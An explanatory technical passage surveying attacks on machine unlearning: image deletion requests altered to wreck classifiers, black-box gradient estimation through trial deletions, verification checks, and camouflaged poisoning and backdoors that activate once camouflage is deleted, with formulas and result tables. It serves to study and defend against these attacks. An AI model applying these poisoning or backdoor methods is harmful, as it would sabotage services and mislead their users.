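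Newer methods need far fewer queries. One in the same comparison averaged 183 per image, or about 73,000 for 400 images. But its alterations were about 20 times larger by total distance, so a server that inspected uploads might notice them more easily. The altered images of Hu and colleagues were hard to tell from the originals. They averaged about 0.97 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity where identical images score 1.

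| | Blending | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Responses needed | Labels | Probabilities for all classes |
| Queries per image | One | From under 200 to over 200,000, depending on the method |
| Images of other classes | Needed | Not needed |
| Architecture, parameters | Not needed | Not needed |

An attacker who skipped the label check could prepare Blending without any queries. Pushing requires much more information from the service. This extra information did not increase the overall damage on CIFAR-10, but it did on STL-10, where Pushing-II caused a 17.4-point drop in the larger test and Blending a 1.2-point drop.

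### Would the server really lack the training data?

Hu and colleagues say a server might hold no training data because contributors may not want the hosting company to store it, and because data protection law may make storage burdensome. They cite Meta's fine of 1.2 billion euros in 2023, but that case concerned the transfer of European users' data to the United States, not a general ban on keeping training data. In *SMS* (2025), a study of how users can verify deletion, the server by contrast trains the model itself on data it has collected.

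Even in the setting of Hu and colleagues, the developer has the training data, so the server could forward each deletion request to the developer, who would check whether the images match that data. Hu and colleagues point out that retraining and redeploying the model for every request would take a lot of resources, but looking up an image would not. The server also needs some record of who contributed data, since only contributors may request deletion.

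If the server or developer keeps copies of the training examples, a user doesn't need to upload an image to have it deleted. The user can identify the example by a number, and the server can apply the update to the stored original. An attacker could then choose which examples to delete but could not alter them, and would be limited to the attacks of Zhao and colleagues.

Fingerprints such as hashes offer weaker protection. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single pixel normally changes the code. The server could store hashes instead of the images and reject any upload that does not match. Hu and colleagues object that hashes could reveal whose data the developer used, and that an honest user's image might fail the check after conversion from PNG to JPEG. A more tolerant fingerprint could accept the converted image, but it might also accept one altered for an attack.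 Huang and colleagues tested six verification schemes and found none that filtered out slightly altered images without rejecting many honest requests.

### Later replies and defences

In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that a hash table prepared by the developer would stop altered requests, and that deleting half of a class would arouse suspicion anyway. They instead propose an attack in which the attacker contributes synthetic images before training and later requests their deletion unchanged. The attacker designs these images so that a few match the average internal representation of many real ones. Two of the researchers also worked on the paper by Hu and colleagues.

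In one test, the attacker knew the whole CIFAR-10 training set and contributed 100 such images. Accuracy was 67.4% after a first-order update removed them, compared with 89.3% after 100 ordinary images were deleted. When the attacker knew only 1% to 10% of the training data, accuracy still fell by at least ten points. This attacker needs no access to the model but has to act before training. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) also uses unaltered deletion requests, and expresses doubt that any defence can fully prevent such attacks.

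Some genuine images may already have the effect that Pushing is meant to produce. In an MNIST test by Jasiorski and colleagues, accuracy was 90.2% after a Hessian-based update deleted 25 images of the digit 7, but 11.7% after it deleted the 25 images with the worst scores, apparently those the model classified with the least confidence. A contributor could look for such images among their own by querying each one once, and the images would pass any hash check. Replacing them with similar spare images and training for five more passes restored accuracy only to 87.7%, and a server without training data would have no spares.

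Several proposals from 2026 do not deal with altered uploads. AIhub's *Does federated unlearning in AI improve data privacy* (2026) recommends checking where deletion requests come from, but the attacker here is a genuine contributor. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* includes malicious requests in its threat model but assumes that nobody has crafted the data to distort the similarity calculation it relies on.

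For language models, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) has the user give only a name instead of uploading examples. The provider works out what the model should unlearn, so the user cannot add hidden information to an example. The choice of name still matters, as Li and colleagues' attack on language models showed. Their defender is not allowed to refuse legitimate requests, and instead keeps a list of subjects that the model must still know about after unlearning.

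The rule in *FedMUA* that shrinks unusually large gradients might work better against Pushing than against AdvUA, because pushed images probably cause harm through large gradients. Nobody appears to have tested the rule against Pushing.

A hosted service can also check the model before putting it back online. Hu and colleagues recommend close monitoring, and their server has a test set for this purpose. The service should measure accuracy separately for each class. In a CIFAR-100 test that pushed 200 apple images towards the sweet pepper class, the model still recognised only two to five of the 71 test apples it had classified correctly before, compared with 54 after an unaltered request. Apples are one class in a hundred, so losing all 54 would lower overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that, even without an attacker, overall accuracy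 can stay high while accuracy falls on the examples most similar to the deleted class. It proposes a way to measure this damage without the retained training data.

If accuracy on one class suddenly collapses, the server can restore the previous parameters and ask the developer to check the request. But a strict limit on accuracy loss would also block honest users, since deleting 2,000 unaltered airplane images lowered accuracy on that class by 17 points. An attacker who altered fewer images could keep the loss within that range.

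## Requests to delete data the model never saw

Unlearning formulas assume that the forget set comes from the training set. In a 2025 ICLR paper, Huang and colleagues describe an attack that exploits an owner's failure to check this. The attacker slightly alters genuine training images and asks the owner to unlearn the altered versions, which the model has never seen. Hu and colleagues' customer also altered images, but only pushed them towards a decision boundary or blended them with others. Huang and colleagues instead optimise the pixels directly to maximise the damage after unlearning, which makes the attack much more harmful. Using ten altered images and full knowledge of the model, they reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 retain set from about 98% to about 7% on average, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

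Whether such a request does harm depends on how the owner deletes data. If nothing in the forget set came from the training set, the retain set is the whole training set, and correct unlearning would leave the model unchanged. An owner who retrains on stored data avoids the harm because there is nothing to remove. A gradient update can still change the model and do harm, because the owner can apply the formula to any example, including one the model never saw.

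The first section's toy model, a single number fitted to 1, 2 and 6, had the value 3. When the owner deleted the 6, a first-order update with a rate of 0.1 moved the model to 2.7. Suppose an attacker asks for the deletion of 60 instead. The gradient for 60 is −57, so the same update moves the model to −2.7, below all the data. Any owner would notice a 60 among such small numbers, but tampering is harder to notice in an image, which has thousands of values that the attacker can each change slightly.

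### Gradient ascent through the unlearning step

The white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and the unlearning algorithm, and has some of the training images. The owner unlearns by gradient ascent on the forget set, in a single step if the request contains fewer than 128 images. The attacker keeps the labels and looks for altered images $X'$ that maximise the loss on the retain set after this step:

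$$\max_{X'}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\big(\theta_u(X')\big), \qquad \theta_u(X') = \theta^* + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(X',\theta^*).$$

In each round, the attacker unlearns the current images on a private copy of the model and measures the copy's loss on retained examples. The attacker then works out how each pixel affected that loss and changes the pixels to raise it. The next round starts from the original model with the new images. An attacker who has only part of the training data would have to estimate the loss from that part.

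The pixels affect the loss only through the unlearned parameters, so the attacker needs the chain rule. Let $v = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_u)$ be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the retain loss fastest. With $v$ held fixed, the gradient for the pixels is

$$\nabla_{X'}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_u) = \eta\,\nabla_{X'}\Big(v^\top\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(X',\theta^*)\Big).$$

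The expression in brackets is large when the unlearning step points along $v$, so the attacker adjusts the images until the owner's update moves the parameters in the most harmful direction. The calculation differentiates once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the pixels, but the expression in brackets is a single number, so the attacker never has to store a matrix of second derivatives. On one graphics processor, a thousand rounds took about 72 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 13 to 29 minutes for ImageNet.

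Qian and colleagues' earlier attack with altered corrections also optimised pixels through the unlearning update, but they used it to change the label of one test image. Huang and colleagues mostly try to reduce accuracy on everything the model has learned. They also tested a version that targets one chosen class, and accuracy fell sharply in that class while the other classes lost less than 10%.

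### Why small alterations can be enough

Huang and colleagues prove that such requests exist for a very simple classifier with two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The model is the sum of all training examples, each multiplied by its label:

$$\hat h = \sum_{(x,y)\in D} y\,x.$$

The classifier labels a new example by the sign of its dot product with $\hat h$. To delete an example, the owner subtracts $y\,x$ from the sum. For an honest request, this gives exactly the same model as retraining.

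The attacker moves each example in the request by a small distance $\varepsilon$ along the direction of $\hat h$, or against it if the label is −1. Each deletion then subtracts the genuine example plus an extra vector of length $\varepsilon$ in the model's direction. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples of length 1, nearly at right angles to one another. The sum that forms the model then has length about 100. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the extra vectors from 200 altered examples add up to length 100 and cancel the model. With a few more altered examples, the model reverses direction and mislabels every example in the retain set. In general, the attacker needs about $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$ altered examples for a training set of size $n$, and does not need to know anyone else's data.

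This unlearning method is exact whenever the request is honest, so a proof of exactness does not protect an owner who accepts data from outside the training set. However, the theorem only partly explains the experiments. It requires more features than the square of the number of examples, which would mean over 100 million features here, and a model trained on so little data relative to its size would predict new examples poorly. The theorem also relies on the effects of many deletions adding up, whereas the experiments averaged the gradients of the forget set, and the networks collapsed after ten deletions. Huang and colleagues suspect that a small change to the pixels can cause a much larger change in a neural network's gradient.

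### Estimating the gradient from loss values

The black-box attacker cannot differentiate through the model, but can obtain the retain loss after the owner has unlearned any candidate request. Let $g(X')$ be this loss. The attacker draws a random direction $\Delta$ of length 1, with one entry for each pixel value in the request, and tries the request once with $\Delta$ added and once with $\Delta$ subtracted. The estimate of the gradient is

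$$\hat\nabla g(X') = \frac{g(X'+\Delta)-g(X'-\Delta)}{2}\;\Delta.$$

Suppose a request has only two pixel values and $\Delta$ is (0.6, 0.8). If the loss is 0.58 after adding $\Delta$ and 0.46 after subtracting it, half the difference is 0.06, so the estimate is $0.06\Delta$, or (0.036, 0.048). The attacker moves the pixels a step in this direction and draws a new $\Delta$. If subtracting had produced the higher loss, the estimate would point the other way.

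In the CIFAR-10 version, the attacker skips the step if neither trial raises the loss above its current value. On ImageNet, this happened so often that Huang and colleagues dropped the rule and averaged the estimates from several directions. The attacker can also keep several altered versions of the request and discard the less harmful ones after each round.

Two trials measure the slope along only one of the request's many directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, so the attacker has 30,720 unknowns in a request for ten images and 307,200 in a request for a hundred. The typical cosine between a random direction and the true gradient is one divided by the square root of the number of unknowns, which is about 0.006 for ten images and 0.002 for a hundred. Averaged over enough directions, the estimates point the right way, but each pair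 of trials contributes very little. Huang and colleagues consider this the likely reason their black-box attack generally works better with small requests.

### What the trial deletions require

The attacker compares losses measured after unlearning, so every trial requires a deletion. With one direction per round, 1,000 rounds take at least 2,000 trial deletions. The ImageNet version, with five directions per round, takes at least 10,000. On the researchers' own hardware, the CIFAR-10 attack finished in about nine minutes. An outsider limited to one deletion request a day on a real service would need about five and a half years for 2,000 trials.

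The formula also compares two versions of a request on the same original parameters, so the owner would have to undo the first deletion before carrying out the second. A real service would normally keep the updated model, and the second trial would then measure the effect of both deletions. Repeated trials might soon damage the model enough to attract attention.

Finally, the attacker needs the loss on the retain set, which is mostly other people's data. This requirement is the easiest to relax, because an attacker who sees class probabilities could estimate the loss from their own images.

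Some systems let a participant send repeated requests and see the result of each. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) describes a malicious participant in federated learning who sends the server made-up data summaries and receives the shared model's updated final layer after each one. This attacker wants to learn about deleted data rather than damage the model, but has the kind of feedback that Huang and colleagues assume. The attack works only if no other participant changes the model during a sequence of trials.

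An attacker without such access could run the trials on a substitute model. However, the attacker could also compute gradients on that model, which would make the random directions unnecessary. The black-box experiment therefore measures how well the attack works without gradients, given unlimited trials.

### Results by size of request

Huang and colleagues measured the damage against an honest request for the same images. For each size, they drew five random forget sets and tried the attack on each with many settings, including different step sizes and numbers of rounds. The accuracy drop for a forget set is the largest one they found:

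$$\max_{\lambda}\big(\text{accuracy after the honest request} - \text{accuracy after the altered request}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ stands for the attack's settings. The table gives the drop on the retain set in percentage points. The means are averages of five best results, so an attacker who had to guess the settings would do worse.

| Dataset and images in the request | White-box, mean | White-box, maximum | Black-box, mean | Black-box, maximum |
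|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 90.68 | 93.73 | 38.97 | 42.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 93.23 | 95.12 | 27.02 | 35.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 91.92 | 94.37 | 15.59 | 20.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 92.39 | 95.45 | 11.89 | 15.30 |
| ImageNet, 10 | 31.98 | 70.56 | 69.03 | 80.32 |
| ImageNet, 20 | 79.63 | 96.37 | 59.54 | 92.83 |
| ImageNet, 50 | 94.79 | 96.81 | 55.80 | 94.61 |
| ImageNet, 100 | 96.68 | 96.88 | 26.43 | 56.04 |

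Taking the maximum across settings is reasonable for a white-box attacker, who can search for the best settings on a private copy of the model. It is less reasonable for a black-box attacker, who would need a new series of trial deletions for every setting. On CIFAR-10, the search covered one to five gradient estimates per candidate and one to three candidates at a time, or 15 combinations for each step size and number of rounds. The most demanding combination, with 5,000 rounds, would need about 150,000 trial deletions.

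The white-box attack on CIFAR-10 worked equally well at every request size. Accuracy on new test images also fell by an average of 80 to 82 points, from about 87% or 88% after an honest request. The black-box attack became weaker as the request grew, and the mean drop for a hundred images was less than a third of the drop for ten.

The published figures for the black-box attack on CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. In their preprint, Huang and colleagues describe a drop of up to 89.6 points in accuracy on the retain set, but their table lists at most 42.06. The abstract in the ICLR proceedings gives test accuracy after the attack as 8.5%, which fits the larger figure. The table implies about 49%, because test accuracy averaged 86.88% after an honest request to delete ten images and the attack lowered it by at most 37.96 points. The table is safer to rely on because it gives the spread across forget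 sets as well as the maximum, and the other two figures don't match any entry in it.

The black-box attack did much more damage on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet requests have more unknowns. Networks for ImageNet usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a request to delete ten images has about 1.5 million unknowns. The owner's unlearning rate was also higher on ImageNet, at 0.05 compared with 0.02 on CIFAR-10, which may have made it easier to make the model collapse.

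Results on ImageNet also varied widely. Black-box requests of 50 images caused a mean drop of 55.80 points with a standard deviation of 45.55, which is consistent with three of the five requests destroying the model and the other two doing almost nothing. With ten images, the black-box attack caused a larger mean drop than the white-box attack (69.03 points against 31.98). Knowing the parameters cannot be a disadvantage, because the white-box attacker could ignore them and run the black-box search. But the exact gradient describes the loss only very close to the current images, so comparing losses a fixed distance apart may work better if the loss changes erratically.

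Huang and colleagues attribute the uneven white-box results for small requests to the unlearning algorithm's sensitivity when there are few examples. They point out that an attacker could exploit this by trying requests of several sizes and sending the most harmful one.

### When the attacker knows less

Huang and colleagues relax three assumptions, one at a time: that the attacker can use the target model to design the request, knows the unlearning algorithm, and has training data.

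In the first test, the attacker trained a substitute ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data. The attacker used the white-box method on this model to design the request, then sent it to the owner of a different model, which came from a 2023 machine unlearning competition and had unknown training details. In the third test, the attacker used the black-box method but started from CIFAR-100 images or random pixels. The table gives the drop on the retain set for both tests, in percentage points.

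| Images in the request | Substitute model, mean | Substitute model, maximum | Random pixels | CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.36 | 68.04 | 67.14 | 30.69 |
| 20 | 29.38 | 37.41 | 65.31 | 26.63 |
| 50 | 11.63 | 14.24 | 44.16 | 14.46 |
| 100 | 3.63 | 3.91 | 20.89 | 8.63 |

For requests of ten images, using the substitute did more damage on average than running thousands of trial deletions on the target itself (48.36 points compared with 38.97). The two methods were nearly equal at 20 images, and trial deletions were better for larger requests. An attacker who cannot test deletions may therefore do about as much damage with a substitute when the request is small. At a hundred images, the substitute was almost useless. A larger request gives the attacker more pixels to adjust, and perhaps more chances to find changes that exploit a peculiarity of the substitute and have no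 effect on the target.

The test used only one pair of models, and the attacker trained the substitute on the same dataset as the target. Huang and colleagues' definition of the accuracy drop also implies that they chose the attack's settings by their effect on the target. If so, the test shares a weakness with the main results, because an attacker who sends a single request cannot choose settings that way.

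In the second test, the attacker knew the parameters but designed the request for the wrong algorithm. The three algorithms were plain gradient ascent and two restrained variants, one using the retain loss and the other a penalty for departing from the original predictions. With 20 images, the maximum drop ranged from 91.30 to 94.20 points across the mismatched pairs, compared with 93.07 to 95.12 when the attacker designed the request for the right algorithm.

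The three algorithms should take nearly the same step on a request for 20 images. Such a request gets only one step, which starts from the original model. At that point the predictions still match the original ones, so the penalty and its gradient are zero and the penalty cannot change the step. The gradient of the retain loss is probably small too, because the model has already learned the retained examples. This similarity would explain why requests transfer so well between the algorithms. It would also explain why neither restraint protected the model in the white-box tests, where the maximum drop was between 89 and 97 points with either of them.

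Altered images would achieve nothing for an attacker who assumed the owner used gradient ascent when the owner actually retrained from stored data. Huang and colleagues tested only methods in the gradient-ascent family and left others to future work.

In the third test, the attacker's access to data is closest to an outsider's. Jasiorski and colleagues use "blind" for an attacker who does not know the training set, as opposed to one who knows the data or can add to it. Surprisingly, random pixels caused more damage than genuine training images at every size, while CIFAR-100 images caused less. This may be because random pixels are unlike anything the model has learned, so they produce large gradients from the start. Huang and colleagues do not report the effect of random pixels without optimisation, which would show how much the trial deletions contributed.

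This blind attacker still needs the trial deletions, and the attacker with the substitute still needs training data. None of the three tests covers an attacker who has neither. Huang and colleagues expect that the owner's checks would probably catch requests built from foreign images or random pixels, since these do not resemble anything in the training set.

### Checking whether a requested image is genuine

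An owner can try to reject altered images by comparing each request with a record of the training data, a check called verification. An honest user's copy may differ slightly from the original, for example after conversion to JPEG, so the check has to tolerate small differences, which an attacker can exploit. Researchers also use "verification" to mean checking whether the owner has really unlearned something, which is the subject of *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025).

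Huang and colleagues tested six checks. In each, the owner rejects an image if its distance from the stored data is above some threshold. An owner without space for all the images can store a short code for each one and use five of the checks. Four of these use perceptual hashes, which, unlike ordinary hashes, change only slightly when an image changes slightly. The fifth, LPIPS, uses a neural network's internal representations to measure how similar two images look. An owner who has kept the images can also use the sixth check, which measures the distance between pixels directly.

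To see whether any threshold would work, they compared altered images with honest ones re-saved as JPEGs at various quality levels. They measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered image lies farther from the stored data than a randomly chosen honest one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect check and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

Suppose three honest copies are at distances 2, 3 and 4 from the originals, and three altered images are at 1, 1.5 and 2.5. The altered image is farther away in only one of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.11. A threshold of 4 accepts all the honest copies and all the altered images. Rejecting every altered image would require a threshold below 1, which would also reject every honest copy.

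Most checks scored above 0.7 when the attacker did not limit the alterations, and LPIPS was highly effective. When the attacker limited the total change to each image, the scores often fell well below 0.5, and LPIPS became the weakest check. The altered images were then closer to the originals than honest JPEG copies were, as in the example. The limit made the attack only slightly less harmful. The pixel-distance check also failed, so keeping the full training set does not help an owner who uses it only to measure distances.

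These checks burden honest users more when their images are more heavily compressed. JPEG quality is commonly set to about 70 to 80 out of 100. Lower settings discard more detail, so the owner needs a more generous threshold to accept the compressed image. *From Anchors to Supervision* cites the difficulty of vetting user-supplied data as a reason for its approach to language models, in which a user supplies only a name.

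### Unlearning the closest stored image

Huang and colleagues propose a better use for the stored images. The owner searches the training set for the image most similar to the one in the request, and unlearns the stored version. The owner finds the original whether the request contains an honest user's compressed photograph or an attacker's altered one. The alterations never enter the gradient calculation, so the owner doesn't need to detect them.

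The protocol requires the owner to keep all the training data, which Hu and colleagues' server could not do. It must also check who is making each request, because every image has a closest match, even one made of random pixels, and a stranger's request would otherwise delete somebody else's photograph. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* likewise recommends ownership checks against made-up requests, but notes that they cannot stop an attacker from learning through valid contributions. Limiting what the attacker learns requires the server to give less feedback, for instance by answering requests in batches or adding noise.

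The attacker can still choose which genuine examples to delete, as in the attacks of Zhao and colleagues. To measure how much this could reduce overall accuracy, Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random selections of each size from the CIFAR-10 training images and unlearned each by gradient ascent. The model's error rate on the retain set was 3.8% after a normal request to delete ten images, but 30.9% after the worst selection. Altered images can do far more damage, but this result probably underestimates the risk from genuine ones, since random search is a crude way to find harmful examples.

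An attacker would need the parameters or a good substitute to find such a selection, but not thousands of images. Someone with twenty images could make 184,756 different requests to delete ten of them. But these requests would all draw on the same twenty images, so the worst of them might be much less harmful than the worst selection from the whole training set.

Small requests are risky partly because the owner averages the gradients of the forget set. With ten images, each has a weight of a tenth, and one unusual image can change the direction of the whole step. With a hundred, the unusual gradients are more likely to cancel out. An owner could therefore wait and process several users' requests together. If an attacker's ten images shared a batch with 90 from honest users, their combined weight in the update would fall to a tenth of what it was. An attacker with many accounts could still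 fill most of the batch.

With exact unlearning, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that the risk grew slightly with larger requests when they retrained the model after 500 random selections of each size. Retraining does not amplify a few unusual gradients, so the harm comes only from the missing data, and larger requests remove more data.

The 3.8% error rate is also not a reliable forecast for honest users, because it comes from random selections, and people's reasons for requesting deletion may make their requests non-random. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* simulates users who request deletion in order of how confidently an outsider could tell that the model was trained on their data, and users whose requests depend on the model's loss on their examples. These users' data could include many unusual examples, so an owner who saw accuracy fall after a valid request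 could not conclude that the sender meant harm.

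## Poisoned training data that takes effect when other data are deleted

Unlearning the stored copy of an image instead of the uploaded one protects the owner from altered deletion requests, but it does not help if the stored images were harmful from the start. In a poisoning attack, the attacker contributes harmful examples to the training data so that the trained model makes mistakes. The attackers in this section also contribute camouflage, examples that cancel the poison's effect during training. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks the owner to delete the camouflage and the owner does so.

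In the six-point example (class A at 0, 2 and 4, class B at 8, 10 and 12), the attacker wants a nearest-neighbour classifier to label a test point at 6.4 as A instead of B. Before training, the attacker contributes a poison example of class A at 5.9 and a camouflage example of class B at 6.5. Neither label looks wrong, because the boundary between the classes is at 6. The closest training point to 6.4 is 6.5, so the label is B. After the owner deletes 6.5, the closest is 5.9, and the label changes to A. Retraining without 6.5 gives the same result because the poison stays in the data.

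Earlier, an attacker who had no right to delete the 8 could not change this label. Planting data removes that obstacle because the attacker deletes only an example they contributed.

Ordinary poisoning takes effect as soon as the owner trains the model, so the owner may notice it in testing. *ReVeil* assumes that the provider checks for poisoning after training, when the camouflage is still in place. The attacker can also choose when the poisoning takes effect. Di, Douglas and colleagues give the example of a social media platform whose filter starts classifying an indecent picture of a politician as safe just before an election.

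### Rehearsing the owner's training

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced camouflaged poisoning. The attacker chooses one test image $x_t$ with the correct label $y_t$, and a wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$ that the model should give it after the camouflage images are deleted. The poison images come from class $y_{\text{adv}}$ and the camouflage images from class $y_t$. The attacker changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels and leaves the labels unchanged, so that a person checking the data would see nothing wrong.

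Training on the poison images should also teach the model the wrong label for $x_t$. To achieve this, the attacker looks for small changes $\Delta_i$ to the poison images $x_i$ that minimise

$$1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t,y_{\text{adv}},\theta_c),\;\sum_i\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i,\theta_c)\Big),$$

where $\theta_c$ contains the parameters of a model trained on clean data. If the value is close to zero, a training step that lowers the loss on the poison images also moves the model towards the wrong label. For the camouflage, the attacker replaces $y_{\text{adv}}$ with $y_t$ and uses a model trained on the clean data and the poison together.

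The attacker prepares the images before the owner trains the first model on the clean data, the poison and the camouflage. Di and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can obtain gradients from a trained model, for example by having the training data, so they say the attack is not black-box. But the attacker never uses the owner's weights, and instead simulates the training and relies on the owner's training turning out similarly. The simulation is also incomplete, because the attacker matches the gradients at a single set of parameters, while training passes through many.

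If there are two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and the loss is $-y f(x,\theta)$, where $f$ is the model's score, the attacker can make camouflage without first training a model. For each poison example $(x,y)$, the attacker adds the same image with the opposite label. The two losses, $-yf(x,\theta)$ and $yf(x,\theta)$, sum to zero for any parameters $\theta$. The cancellation is exact only for this loss, and the model's owner can easily find identical images with opposite labels.

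### How often the poison stays hidden

In the main tests, the owner unlearned by retraining from scratch on CIFAR-10. About 300 training images were poison and another 300 were camouflage, together 1.2% of the data. Di and colleagues counted the attack as successful only if the model labelled the chosen image correctly before the deletion and wrongly afterwards. They report percentages from five trials per architecture, which correspond to these counts:

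| Architecture | Poison works without camouflage | Camouflage also hides it |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The attack failed in 16 of the 30 trials. In ten of these, the poison worked but the camouflage failed to hide it, so the model mislabelled the image before any deletion. Hiding the poison was thus harder than making it work. The attacker also has to balance the amounts of poison and camouflage. On ResNet-18, doubling the poison from 1% to 2% of the data without adding camouflage reduced the camouflage's success rate from 80% to 20%. Average accuracy on other images fell by no more than about 0.3 percentage points in any test in the table.

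On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the attacker altered about 13% of the training images. Even so, the poison worked in only 40% of trials on ResNet-18, and the camouflage hid it in half of those.

Di and colleagues argue that a low success rate is not an obstacle, because the attacker can repeat the attack on their own computer and use a version that works. With a success rate of 20%, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. This argument assumes that an attack that works on the attacker's computer will also work on the owner's model. Di and colleagues tested part of this assumption by designing the attack on one architecture and training the victim on another, and they report that the attack transfers. But they ran only three trials for each pair of architectures, so a pair's measured success rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse to show how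 much a wrong guess about the architecture lowers the success rate.

Di and colleagues also tested the attack when the owner collects only some of the attacker's images. When 10% of the poison and camouflage was missing, the poison worked in 60% of trials and the camouflage hid it in 33% of those. When 30% was missing, the figures rose to 100% and 80%. Losing more images is unlikely to help the attacker, so the difference is probably noise from running only five trials.

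### Backdoors with correctly labelled camouflage

A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's label to any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim image before training. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. Zhang, Sun and colleagues combined backdoors with camouflage in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023). In *UBA-Inf* (2024), Huang, Mao and Zhong adapted this combination for an attacker with black-box access.

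The attacker contributes some images with the trigger and the wrong label, and others with the trigger and the correct label. As long as both are in the training data, the model learns that the trigger is a poor predictor of the class. Once the owner deletes the correctly labelled trigger images, only the association between the trigger and the wrong label is left.

The attacker strengthens the camouflage using a substitute model, a public network trained on ImageNet. Influence functions estimate how changing one training example would affect the model's loss on other examples. They use the inverse Hessian, much as the second-order update does. The attacker changes the pixels of the camouflage images by up to 2 of 255 levels in the direction that most increases the loss on the backdoor images. This requires some data similar to the owner's, and in the experiments the attacker used a tenth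 of the training set, which is a lot for an outsider to have.

The table gives the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label, and the accuracy on ordinary images, for a ResNet-18 variant and a patch trigger. For CIFAR-10 without shards, the attacker contributed 600 backdoor and 200 camouflage images, or 1.6% of the data. In the other two rows, which involve shards or another dataset, the attacker contributed 3% and 1.5%.

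| Dataset and unlearning method | Attack success before deletion | Attack success after deletion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full retraining | 21.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, SISA with five shards | 17.0% | 99.9% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, first-order update | 21.9% | 83.6% | 93.3% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PUMA (uses the Hessian) | 21.9% | 80.4% | 93.3% | 89.5% |
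| Tiny-ImageNet, full retraining | 16.6% | 92.3% | 55.6% | 56.1% |

The attack worked best with exact unlearning, because it removed the camouflage completely. Before deletion, about one in five triggered CIFAR-10 images already received the wrong label, so the backdoor was not fully hidden, but an owner who does not know the trigger would not run this test. More camouflage hides the backdoor better. With 200 backdoor and 1,000 camouflage images, the attack's success rate before deletion was only 2.3%.

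Using a substitute that didn't match the target weakened the attack very little. Against a VGG-16 target, the attack's success rate before deletion was 16.5% with camouflage made on another VGG-16 and 22.2% with camouflage made on the public network. After unlearning with PUMA, it was 85.3% with the matching substitute and 90.0% with the public one. The substitute only helps to design the camouflage, which the deletion removes. The trigger and its wrong labels remain, and the attacker can produce those without any model.

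Huang, Mao and Zhong also compared their camouflage with the method of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10. With the older method, the attack's success rate was 36.7% before deletion. Both attacks reached 100% after full retraining, but the older one reached only 50% to 53% after the two approximate deletion methods.

Some services keep training their models on new data, which gradually erases a backdoor. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after about 20 passes through the new data. When the attacker waited for the hidden backdoor to fade and then had the camouflage deleted, the success rate rose again and stayed above 50% for about 80 passes. The attacker can track the decline by sending triggered images to the service, and request the deletion when it is most useful.

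### Choosing the deletions after training

In the attacks described so far, the attacker decides before training which examples to delete later. In *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (AAAI 2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues let the attacker choose after training instead. They tested one version of the attack with poisoning and one without.

The attacker without poisoning contributes ordinary data and designs a trigger only when the model is finished. The attacker chooses deletion variables $\omega_j$, like those of Zhao and colleagues, together with a faint pattern $\tau$ to minimise

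$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta_u)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}(\theta_u,\tau)+\gamma\sum_j\omega_j.$$

The first term is the unlearned model's loss on ordinary images with their correct labels. The second is its loss on images with the trigger and the attacker's label, and the third penalises large requests.

On CIFAR-10, a white-box attacker who had contributed 10% of the training data succeeded on 72.3% of triggered images after a first-order update. The deletion requests covered 2.1% of the training set, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.0% to 87.1%. An attacker who had contributed 50% of the data succeeded on 92.3% of triggered images with requests covering 4.1% of the training set, but accuracy fell to 78.9%, a loss the model's owner would probably notice.

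Random deletions combined with a random trigger succeeded less than 2% of the time in these two tests. This comparison is weak because the attacker had optimised the trigger as well as the deletions, and the optimised trigger might work without any deletion, as an adversarial example does. Liu and colleagues do not report how well the optimised trigger works on the original model, so the deletions may account for only part of the attack's success.

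The version with poisoning allows a better comparison of chosen and random deletions. The attacker picks the class that the model should later assign to images with a fixed trigger, then adds the trigger to a few training images of that class and keeps their correct labels. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the trigger worked on 37.4% of images before any deletion. After chosen deletions, it worked on 58.4% if the attacker had contributed 10% of the data and on 86.3% if the attacker had contributed 50%. After random deletions, the corresponding rates were 31.2% and 26.7%, so the choice of deletions mattered here.

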